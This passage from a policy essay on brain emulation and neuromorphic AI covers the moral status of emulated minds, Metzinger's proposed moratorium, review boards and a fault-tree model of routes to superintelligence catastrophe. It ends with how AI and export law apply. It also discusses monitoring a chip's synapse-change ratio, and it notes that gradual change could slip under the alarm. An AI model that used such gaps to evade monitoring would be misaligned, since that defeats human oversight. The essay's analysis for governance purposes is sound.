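| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning (1988); recurrent networks (1990); experience replay (1992); the ReLU, a simple rule for an artificial neuron's output (2011); attention (2014) |
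| None | 13 | Among them backpropagation (1986), the transformer design behind today's language models (2017) and training on human feedback (2022) |

Even some of the weaker links are questionable. Temporal-difference learning teaches a program by comparing its successive predictions. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine cells behave in a similar way, nearly ten years after the algorithm was published, so here AI helped to explain the brain. The memo cites the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman, who argues that ideas have mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience. Even convolutional networks differ from the brain, because they use the same connection strengths at every point in an image, which real neurons could hardly do.

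Counting innovations understates neuroscience's influence on AI. The idea of the neural network came from neuroscience, and most of the other entries are ways to build or train neural networks, so they would not exist in their present form without it. But that idea is decades old, and none of the 13 innovations on the list since 2011 has a strong connection to the brain.

The memo also argues that AI companies, which spend 100 to 200 billion dollars a year on research, would presumably fund more neuroscience if it were good value. This is weaker evidence, because companies often neglect research that may take decades to pay off. Some investors are now funding it anyway. Flourish's 500 million dollars alone is at least a quarter of what the memo assumes the whole world spends on relevant neuroscience in a year.

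The critic accepts that AI has borrowed little from the brain, but thinks this is because neuroscientists still can't explain how the brain produces intelligence and so have had little to offer. The historical record fits that explanation just as well as it fits the idea that AI doesn't need the brain.

A map of the fly brain's wiring has been public since 2024, and the best-known programs built on fly wiring so far play video games badly. This is only limited evidence for Byrnes's view that a map without the learning rules gives AI developers little to work with, because two years is a short time and a fly's brain is much simpler than a human's.

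The record is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few years of mapping the brains of worms, flies and mice. It is little help in predicting what would happen if a project discovered how human synapses store what a person learns, because nobody has ever had that knowledge to use in AI. An early sign of trouble would be an artificial network that used a learning rule copied from real synapses and learned new tasks from far fewer examples than other AI needs.

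## Could the copied mind itself be harmed?

A faithful copy of a person could suffer if suffering depends on how a brain works, but perhaps not if it depends on what the brain is made of. Nobody knows which is true. Engineers will face this question long before they copy a human, because they will have to run many flawed copies of animals first. The question also affects the safety tests described earlier. It would be rather cruel to offer a copy a bribe, erase its memory and offer a larger one if the copy can feel, although this is good engineering if it feels nothing.

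### Why a copy is a harder case than a chatbot

A chatbot's complaints of pain are very little evidence that it feels pain, because it learned to write from people, who often complain. A copy of the woman who burned her hand is a harder case. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's description of an emulation as having essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. If the copy touched a simulated stove, the events that a burn causes in her brain would have counterparts in the copy, and these would affect its behavior in the same way.

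Functionalists, who identify a mental state with the job it does, would conclude that the copy was in pain. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that if one being deserves moral consideration and another doesn't, there must be a relevant difference between them. The woman and her copy would share memories, fears and hopes. Anyone who wanted to treat them differently would have to point to some other difference, such as what they are made of, and explain why it matters.

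Some philosophers think it does matter. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that consciousness might depend on a system's physical material as well as its organisation, so a computer could reproduce everything a brain does and still feel nothing. Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. The last column of this table applies each one to copies with errors or missing parts:

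| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Faithful copy on an ordinary computer | Flawed or partial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | The mind has a thought about that state | Conscious | Conscious if it can still monitor its own states |
| Global workspace | Reasoning, speech and movement can all draw on it | Conscious | Conscious if its parts still share information in this way |
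| Biological | The brain's own electrical and chemical machinery produces it | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Under the first two theories, a patch of visual cortex running alone would probably feel nothing, while a whole brain with badly tuned synapses might feel a great deal. The biological theory rules out feeling in all the software copies, but not in the rack of 16 million living human neurons described earlier.

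The philosopher Ned Block supports the biological theory with an experiment on memory. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then points to a row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. If the experimenter asks for all 12 letters, they still name only three or four. Block concludes that they consciously saw every letter but could report only a few, so being conscious of something can't simply mean having it available to report.

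That is a fair objection to the global workspace theory, but it doesn't show that consciousness needs living cells. Consciousness might depend on some other function, such as a brief visual memory, which a computer could also have. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility.

He also considers a middle position, that function matters but includes the chemistry inside and around neurons. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons work, and in the worm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. The minimum criteria for an emulation don't mention these chemicals. A copy could therefore meet the criteria and still lack much of what gives a person moods, or have moods quite unlike those of the person copied.

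Even a copy that felt nothing might have moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say the debate over whether moral status requires consciousness is far from settled. Someone who thinks wishes matter in themselves could object to deleting a copy that had asked to keep running.

### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, responds to this uncertainty with a principle of analogy. As quoted by BioEdge, the principle is that people should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. A team with an emulated mouse would follow the rules for laboratory mice. Sandberg also suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers and a high quality of life, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

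Following the rule avoids real cruelty if the mouse can feel, and at worst the team wastes some effort on its comfort. But the rule also carries over people's existing attitudes toward the original animal. Researchers kill fruit flies in large numbers, usually without any ethical review, so a team, even one sure that an emulated fly was conscious, could follow the rule and still treat it just as casually.

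The principle is also a poor guide to defective copies. An emulated mouse with the wrong simulated hormones might be in constant distress even though the original was comfortable. Engineers can hardly avoid making such copies, because they find many errors only by running a model. In the talk that Gizmodo describes, Sandberg warned that human copies might have lives not worth living and be unable to express their wishes. He also pointed out that simulated animals could replace some laboratory animals, but that making them accurate will probably require experiments on real ones. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes him as not wanting "to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses".

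A short test could contain a lot of suffering. If a hundred defective human copies ran at five times normal speed for a month, together they would live through about 42 years of experience. At the earlier price this would cost about five billion dollars, which gives human copies some protection for now, but mouse copies would be far cheaper to run.

### Consent, deletion and duplication

A person can agree to a scan, but the copy has to live in the computer. The copy would remember agreeing, which helps, but it might change its mind within an hour. A badly damaged copy might not understand when asked whether it still agrees.

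Deleting a copy is harder to judge than a death because the copy may be restorable from a backup. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as saying that death is bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. If operators destroy a copy and then restore it from a backup, it loses only its memories since the backup, which Sandberg calls a partial death. By this reasoning, restarting a copy after every shift erases a day of memories each time. Deleting a copy that has lived for five years without a backup erases five years of memories and a person who may have become quite different from the original.

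Sandberg also asks when operators should switch a suffering copy off, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead. By the earlier estimates, running a copy costs about 600 million dollars a year, but storing its 2.7 petabytes would take only about 135 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Pausing a distressed copy would stop its suffering at once, and the stored copy might later be repaired. So operators have little excuse for deleting a human copy, even if they can't afford to run it.

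Kent imagines several isolated computers running exactly the same life of the same person, Alice, including every random event. They might contain many valuable lives or one life that happens several times. The same doubt applies to harm, since an hour of pain felt by a thousand identical copies might count as a thousand hours or as one. Kent notes that copying one scan many times would probably be cheaper than scanning many people, so the question could become practical. Most real copies would soon diverge, and then there would be little reason to count them as one.

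An operator could duplicate, pause or edit a copied mind without anyone outside the building noticing. Chomanski (2022) argues that this vulnerability is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. That seems right, because a copy that relies on a kind engineer usually can't follow if that engineer leaves the company.

Protecting copies may also conflict with protecting people from them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them without letting them endanger humanity. The safety tests, for example, involve deceiving a copy and watching it for years, which could be mistreatment.

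### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should create such beings yet. In a 2003 passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagined researchers asking to engineer human infants with mental disabilities to study their development. Any decent ethics committee would refuse. He argued that the first conscious machines could be in the same position as those infants, with all kinds of deficits that they would experience and no representative on any committee. The comparison suits early brain copies particularly well because they would be damaged versions of minds that once worked.

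In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that people should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, so the increase could be enormous and irreversible. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk blindly. He also wants governments to fund research on suffering, whose results could end the ban early or extend it beyond 2050.

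To begin that research, he lists four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

- it is conscious;
- it has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences pain as its own;
- some of its states are negative, meaning that it wants them to end;
- it experiences those states as simply real and can't step back from them.

Metzinger would give moral consideration to any system that met all four of these conditions, though he doesn't claim that they are enough for suffering. Designers of brain-like AI could try to leave one out, for example by building a machine that always recognised its model of itself as only a model. People copying a brain don't have that option if they want a faithful copy. If functionalism is true, a faithful copy of a person who can suffer meets all four conditions, and removing one would mean it was no longer a faithful copy of that person.

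Commercial pressure could push designers of brain-like AI the other way. Metzinger warns that artificial suffering would become profitable if it made machines learn faster, for instance by giving them a motivation they couldn't turn off. Similarly, a child who touches a hot stove quickly learns to avoid it because the child can't turn off the pain.

The ban would probably not cover most neuromorphic chips and wiring maps, but it would clearly cover a project to build a conscious copy of a human mind. The word "knowingly" complicates other cases, because a company that sincerely believed software could never feel anything might escape the ban, while a more worried company doing the same work would have to stop.

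### Objections to the moratorium

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. The error is presumably applying to machines a concept that only makes sense for living creatures. This view is possible, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Metzinger also doesn't assume that machines would suffer as humans do. He thinks their suffering could be so alien that people might fail to notice it.

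Metzinger's assumption that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness is easier to challenge. Someone who gives them equal weight could object that a ban would also prevent many good lives. In Kent's thought experiment, people create copies purely because they think a typical human life is good in itself. Metzinger could reply that a delay until 2050 only postpones those lives, whereas a mistake might be impossible to undo.

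The moratorium might also prevent the research needed to lift it. Metzinger admits that the research he wants on suffering may produce the first artificial suffering, and that a better understanding of suffering could help malicious people cause it. These are serious problems, but researchers could learn a good deal from humans and animals without building anything that might have feelings.

His argument is more convincing for brain copies than for AI in general, because anyone copying a whole brain is trying to reproduce the parts of us that suffer, and most AI developers aren't.

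### Is the simulated fly conscious?

The question became public when Eon Systems released its virtual fly. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* on 8 March that nobody knew what the fly's experience was. He said Eon took the possibility of experience seriously and was working to give the fly a rich environment, because people who build such beings have to care about them.

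Andregg soon went further, saying in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a Verge article mirrored on TechYes, that he and his colleagues think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reports that Eon expects a perfect simulation of a brain to be conscious. Many functionalists would agree, but this fly is nowhere near a perfect simulation. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that Eon was not faithfully simulating even the fly's brain. The philosopher Tom McClelland said that at best Eon had uploaded some of the fly's mind.

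In September, after the video-game demonstrations, a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault answered that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". His denial also applies to Eon's fly, though he was not writing about Eon in particular.

Mineault is probably right. Andregg's examples show only that the model responds to simulated smells, sights and tastes, much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke. Since the model has no hunger or other internal drive, it is hard to see which of its states it could want to end, so it probably fails Metzinger's third condition. But nobody can yet rule out that it suffers, since scientists don't agree on whether living flies are conscious.

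Lifelike movement can't show whether a copied mind can be harmed, because trained body software produced it even with a worm's wiring. For better evidence, researchers could look for an injury that changes a living fly's behaviour for hours and makes it give up food it would normally take, with both effects depending on particular neurons. They could then check whether the same neural activity appears in a model and has the same effects. Eon's simulated fly would probably fail this test, because such a lasting change probably needs plasticity or slow chemical signals, and the model has neither. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) calls for agreed success criteria for each goal in brain emulation, and passing a test like this could be one of them.

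A model that passed would share whatever mechanism produces the fly's reaction. A supporter of the biological theory could accept every measurement and still deny that the model felt anything. Asking a copy of a human mind wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. A faithful copy of the woman would say that the stove hurt whether or not it felt pain, because that is what she would say.

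## Should such projects be restricted?

Brain-like chips and most brain mapping probably don't need special restrictions, because rules broad enough to cover them would greatly hinder medicine and neuroscience and prevent little harm. The case is stronger for reviewing projects before they start if they try to work out how human neurons learn or plan to run a copy of a human brain. Funders and governments can control the money, microscopes and donated tissue needed to copy a human brain, although nobody could enforce a worldwide ban on the ideas involved.

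### Does the difficulty make rules unnecessary?

If a copy of a human mind is decades away, anyone who writes rules for it now will probably guess wrong about how it works. A ban might also prevent very little. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that copies are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, even after engineers compress them into smaller networks. The memo is about whether to invest in emulation, though, not whether to restrict it.

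The opposing view is that partial results could help AI developers long before anyone finishes a copy, and that rules are easiest to introduce before an industry exists. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, describes a field of a few hundred researchers in academic laboratories. A handful of funders and journals could change what many of them work on. A company that had spent a billion dollars on microscopes would fight any rule that stopped it from using them. Given Flourish's 500 million dollars, rules may not stay easy to introduce for long.

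The difficulty of copying a human brain is a good reason to wait before writing rules about finished copies, such as how many may run or who may own one. Scanning a human brain would require thousands of microscopes, so governments should have years of warning. Some supporters of emulation also argue that a copy accurate enough to work would largely keep the person's motives, so governments could prepare for it without supervising the research. That reasoning doesn't cover partial results, because the research itself could do harm before anyone finishes a copy. A single laboratory might discover how human synapses store lasting memories and publish the answer before any government knew about the project.

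### What would each option forbid?

The broadest proposal comes from the critic who argues that partial copies would speed up AI. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the critic objects to any research that helps people recreate on a computer how the brain produces human intelligence. Read literally, that could include dementia research that models how disease weakens synapses in the hippocampus, a region people need to form new memories.

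The critic doesn't seem to want to stop such work. The critic thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce a dangerous partial copy soon, and would accept some risk from connecting brains to computers if this could make people more intelligent. A funder can weigh such risks and benefits case by case, but a treaty would need a definition of restricted work that excluded the dementia laboratory.

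*We probably shouldn't solve consciousness* proposes that governments regulate neuroscience to prevent the creation of artificially conscious beings, because people who learned the exact mechanisms of consciousness might be able to build it. Metzinger's moratorium has a similar aim, but he wants more research on suffering. Inspectors would have no agreed test for consciousness under either plan, so they would have to judge projects largely by their goals. A ban on building conscious machines would harm medicine much less than limits on studying consciousness, because doctors need to understand consciousness to tell whether an unresponsive patient is aware.

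Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, consider review boards that would judge projects one at a time. A board could refuse a project, move money to a safer one or set guidelines for what researchers publish.

Byrnes, like Marblestone and Payne, would rather choose what to fund. Byrnes wants funders to support maps that help explain human drives, but not work that would reveal how the cortex learns. Byrnes says he had a part in creating an essay proposing such maps, and that a White House document on funding priorities later cited it. Others have suggested funding better brain scanning but not better models of neurons, since the models would be more useful to AI developers. Funders can apply either policy without a new law, but they can't stop private investors from paying for the work they reject.

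Choosing between secrecy and openness is harder. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research if computers can be made secure. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, also want researchers on brain-inspired AI to publish their design decisions and the origins of their data so that outsiders can check them. The critic would prefer people to be afraid of sharing certain ideas. Publication can help an inspector find a fault, but it can also help a rival copy the method. A sensible compromise would be to publish safety tests and withhold newly discovered learning rules, though this would also keep those rules from doctors who want them to treat memory loss.

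Some people oppose any restriction on these projects or want to encourage them instead. One reader of the critic's essay thinks leaks would hardly matter, and favours subsidising emulation if governments ban AGI research. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests trying to develop digital people before human-level AI, though it concedes that there is only a small chance of success. A researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, said that serious emulation work could be tremendously valuable to neuroscience because it forces researchers to face some of the field's most basic problems. The researcher also warned that if the science is careless, people could sacrifice their health or agency to build a digital model that isn't really them. Ordinary rules against misleading medical claims might deal with that danger.

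| Option | Supporters | What it would stop | Who could check | Cost to medicine and neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma, loss of funding and a treaty | The critic | Projects aimed at a human copy, and work on how brains produce intelligence | Colleagues and funders; governments for large projects | High if the definition is loose |
| Ban on conscious machines | Metzinger; *We probably shouldn't solve consciousness* | Attempts to create artificial consciousness, and perhaps research into how consciousness works | Ethics committees, without an agreed test | Low for a ban on building, high for a ban on studying |
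| Review boards | Barrett and Baum | Projects that a board considers too risky | A national board | Delays for many projects, refusal for some |
| Selective funding | Byrnes; Marblestone and Payne | Nothing directly | Each funder | Less money for research on the cortex |
| Withholding dangerous results | The critic | Publication of some methods | Journals and the researchers themselves | Slower progress on memory and learning |
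| Openness | Eckersley and Sandberg; Kashif and colleagues | Secret projects | Anyone with the expertise | Low |
| No special rule | Readers who think leaks would hardly matter | Nothing | Existing regulators | None |

Selective funding and review boards look like the most practical restrictions, because funders and boards can distinguish a project to map a mouse's hypothalamus from one to extract the learning rules of human cortex.

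### How would a review board work?

Barrett and Baum model the routes to catastrophe with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for accidents in nuclear power stations. The harmful outcome is at the top, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. Two events joined by "and" must both happen to cause the event above them, but either is enough if they are joined by "or".

In their tree, several routes lead to an AI that can improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. One is whole brain emulation, another is partial brain emulation, which they call neuromorphic AI, and the rest don't involve the brain. Any one route is enough, so closing one leaves the others open.

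They give no probabilities, but the logic is easy to illustrate. Let *n* be the chance that somebody builds such an AI from a partial brain emulation, *w* the chance that it comes from a whole one, and *o* the chance that it comes from anything else. If the three are independent, the total chance is:

1 − (1 − n)(1 − w)(1 − o)

Suppose that *n* is 5 per cent and *w* is 1 per cent, and that perfect boards could reduce both to zero:

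| | Chance from other AI (*o*) | Total without boards | Total with perfect boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development continues | 60% | 62.4% | 60% |
| Governments pause other AI | 5% | 10.7% | 5% |

Even perfect control of brain research makes little difference while other AI advances freely, but during a pause it removes about half of the remaining chance. The table leaves out leaks from brain research into other AI, which would raise *o* and make the boards more valuable. It still shows why someone who expects no pause can reasonably care much less than the critic does about restricting emulation.

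Barrett and Baum suggest that boards might work better for neuromorphic AI than for an AI that emerges from the internet, because neuromorphic AI could require large, dedicated projects. A board can question the people running such a project, but it would have nobody in particular to question about an AI that emerged from the internet.

Emulation also requires all three of these steps: scanning the brain, turning the images into a digital description, and running that description as a simulation. A board could prevent a finished copy by blocking any one of them. But blocking scans would not stop a laboratory from working out how neurons change as they learn, which is the knowledge AI developers would most want. A board worried about this knowledge leaking would have to look most closely at the research behind the simulation.

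Barrett and Baum compare the boards to the review that the United States Department of Health and Human Services uses for biomedical research that could also do harm. The department uses it to decide whether to fund a project and what safety procedures to require. A brain research board could similarly ask whether a project would reveal a learning method that works outside the brain, and who would receive the data.

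The board would often be wrong. Suppose it reviewed 100 projects, of which five would reveal something dangerous. If it caught four of those five and wrongly refused one in ten of the others, it would stop four dangerous projects and nine or ten harmless ones. One of those harmless projects might have led to a useful treatment for epilepsy. Mistakes would do less harm if the board only delayed publication or asked for tighter control of the data.

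Barrett and Baum acknowledge that judging the risk could be difficult. A national board might have no power over research abroad without a treaty, and it could miss secret projects. Encouraging safety research is easier because it needs no formal institution, but it may have less effect. The people encouraging it still have to know which research makes people safer.

### Could anyone stop the research?

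The critic thinks a treaty, professional norms, social stigma and broad public agreement could together delay AGI considerably. The critic accepts that nobody can stop people from having ideas, but researchers who feel guilty about some kinds of work, or fear what their colleagues will think, are less likely to discuss or share it. This pressure wouldn't last forever, and the critic doesn't claim it would stop every idea from spreading.

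Byrnes thinks such a worldwide change of attitude is extraordinarily unlikely. He says people have warned about AI since Alan Turing, and almost nobody cared until very powerful AI seemed close. He thinks that even now people are mainly open to restricting the kind of AI they expect to arrive soon, and would be much less willing to restrict small experiments with other methods, which researchers can run cheaply and post online.

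Byrnes also says that anyone on Earth may legally do basic research that could lead to cheap uranium enrichment or to plagues made in a garage, and that nobody has ever had the job of checking it. The United States once tried to control the export of an algorithm, but he says that the controls were totally ineffective and that a court struck them down as unconstitutional.

His claim about biology goes too far, because under the review Barrett and Baum describe, someone is responsible for checking some of this research. But that review depends on the government's power to withhold funding, so it supports his broader point that governments find it hard to police ideas they don't fund.

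Byrnes also worries that, under almost every option, researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of people who fear those models. They describe their work as making AI more "controllable" or "robust", and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it. He compares them to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power. A company looking for the brain's learning method could make the same appeal, since many people would find a brain-like machine more reassuring than a chatbot. A board or funder would therefore have to judge what the work might reveal, because it could learn very little from the researchers' good intentions.

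The two also disagree about how long AGI will take. The critic thinks it will probably take more than 20 years, while Byrnes puts the chance of that slightly below 50 per cent. The critic would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years in exchange for an extra 0.1 percentage points' chance of solving alignment within ten years, though these are rough numbers that the critic doesn't claim to have thought through. Byrnes doubts that such a pause will happen.

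Byrnes is more convincing about ideas than about a complete human copy. Two people with a laptop can test a new learning rule, but a human copy needs a preserved brain, thousands of microscopes, perhaps thousands of staff and a large data centre to run on. Ethics committees already review most research on human patients and tissue, though they mainly ask whether the work could harm the donor and seldom consider what other people might build from the results. Governments could require them to consider this too, without policing every small AI experiment. The critic's proposal is therefore fairly practical for the last stages of a human emulation, but much harder to apply to the earlier discoveries that worry the critic most.

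### Would present AI law reach a brain-like machine?

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. A system that helps to diagnose patients can fall under the Act's high-risk rules whether it runs on a neuromorphic chip or an ordinary one, though most of those rules do not yet apply. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developers used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, since more computation usually produces a more capable model.

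Kashif and colleagues argue that the threshold doesn't suit neuromorphic chips. Such a chip works mainly when spikes arrive, and a spike is not the kind of arithmetic operation that the law counts. Counting is also harder if a chip keeps learning after its owner buys it, because its training has no obvious end. Developers train an ordinary model before releasing it, so a regulator can add up the operations when training ends.

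An energy comparison shows how far below the threshold a small device would stay. Kashif and colleagues give the power of an Nvidia H100 as 700 watts. Assume that it performs 400 trillion operations a second during training, roughly 40 per cent of its top speed for this kind of work. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then take about 6.9 million chip-hours and 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, without counting cooling or other equipment:

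| | Power | Time | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic device | 50 watts | 1 year | 438 |
| Human brain | 20 watts | 25 years | 4,380 |
| Training run at the threshold | 700 watts per chip | 6.9 million chip-hours | 4.9 million |

The training run uses about 11,000 times as much energy as the device uses in a year. If the device needed as much energy per operation as an H100, it would perform about 9 × 10²⁰ operations in a year. Even if it were a thousand times as efficient, it would reach only 9 per cent of the threshold.

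A person grows from a newborn into a 25-year-old on about a thousandth of the energy used in the training run. A machine that learned as efficiently could become very capable while staying far below the threshold. No neuromorphic device can do anything like this today, so for now the threshold leaves out devices such as heat sensors and parcel sorters, which don't need to be covered.

If a company sold 100,000 devices and combined what they learned into one model, the devices would together use about nine times as much energy in a year as the training run. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count this as one very large training run or 100,000 small ones.

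A copied brain fits the threshold even less well, because the Act counts operations used for training, and a copy gets most of its abilities from the scan. On a strict reading, engineers might run a copy of a physicist with almost no training operations to declare. If the operations used to run the copy also counted, a detailed human copy would pass 10²⁵ after about eight days, at the earlier estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or after about 11 months if its program skipped idle synapses.

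The Act addresses some of these problems. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The Act's definition of AI also includes systems that adapt after people start using them. But the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory could probably run an experimental brain copy without meeting these requirements.

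### What could regulators measure instead?

Kashif and colleagues' main example doesn't quite support their case about thresholds. They cite a test in which IBM's NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip, produced about 73 times as much text per unit of energy as an H100 GPU while running a language model with 3 billion connection weights. NorthPole only runs networks that are already trained, so the operations used in training would count towards a threshold as usual, whichever chip ran the model afterwards. The H100 also handled one request at a time in the test, while the NorthPole system handled 28. This favours NorthPole because GPUs are much more efficient when they handle many requests together.

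They are more persuasive about inspection. An auditor can test a system from outside, examine its connection weights, or study the records of its development. All three methods work best if the system stays the same. If a chip in a car changes its synapses on every journey, the version an auditor approved in March may no longer exist in June. Its training data would include whatever the car passed, so nobody could fully document it or ask everyone in it for consent.

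This problem is worst for analog devices, whose settings may be impossible to read exactly. Digital chips such as SpiNNaker2 have readable memory, so a regulator could require their owners to save a dated copy of the weights every week. Investigators could then load the last copy saved before an accident and test how it behaved.

Kashif and colleagues propose two new measurements. The first is the energy a chip uses to produce one answer on a standard test. They report that Intel's Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy need 10 to 30 millijoules. This measurement would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, because harmless devices such as hearing aids also need chips that use very little energy.

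Their second measurement is more useful for safety. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a signal whenever a learning rule changes a synapse, so a regulator could track the share of synapses that change in a given period:

weight-change ratio = synapses changed ÷ total synapses

If a chip has a million synapses and 200 of them change in an hour, the ratio of changed synapses to the total is 0.0002. If 50,000 change in the next hour, the ratio rises to 0.05. That might mean that the chip has received a new kind of input or that somebody has tampered with it, and the operator could limit what the chip does until an engineer has checked it. Monitoring the ratio would not require anyone to reveal the weights.

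A slow change could go undetected. If the alarm went off at 1 per cent an hour, a chip that changed a different 0.9 per cent of its synapses every hour could replace nearly everything it had learned in less than five days. Changing a few synapses might also matter far more than changing thousands of others. The ratio would therefore work better alongside regular tests of behaviour and saved copies of the weights.

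Kashif and colleagues also want regulators to classify machines by how easily people can inspect them, and manufacturers to build in secure logs or fixed limits on energy use. A secure log seems worth having in any device that learns while it drives a car or monitors a heart. An energy limit is less promising, because a chip can learn something harmful without using much power.

Some of the law they analyse is out of date. They list a 2023 American executive order and a proposed Canadian act among binding laws, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the Canadian bill lapsed the same month. This doesn't affect their technical argument, though there are now fewer laws that might fail to cover neuromorphic chips.

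### A law that names "neural computers"

Kashif and colleagues compare seven AI frameworks from Europe, North America, China and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and report that none has a provision written specifically for neuromorphic chips. Export law does mention such hardware. The UK Government publishes a 2020 text of the European Union's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list includes "neural computers", defined as devices designed or modified to mimic one or more neurons, with hardware that can change the strengths and number of its connections in response to earlier data.

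That definition fits some brain-like machines better than others. A nanowire network seems to qualify, because its junctions change and its wires can break and reconnect. NorthPole probably doesn't qualify, because it doesn't learn while it runs. A chip that learns by changing the strengths of a fixed set of connections is a doubtful case. A copy of a human brain running on ordinary GPUs would not be a neural computer, because the brain-like part would be software.

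The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) sets out what exporters needed permission to send abroad in December 2025, and it still has a category for computers. Its definition of controlled "technology" includes formulas, algorithms and source code needed to develop a listed item. Lists of this kind generally exempt basic scientific research and anything already public, so they would do little to stop a university from publishing a learning rule. They also don't stop a company from building or using a neural computer in its own country.

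Export law offers one useful model for restricting brain-like machines without harming patients. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) exempts equipment specially designed for medical use, even if it contains a part that the dual-use list controls. Under a similar exemption, a company could export an epilepsy implant containing a neuromorphic chip, but would still need permission to export the chip by itself if the chip were listed.
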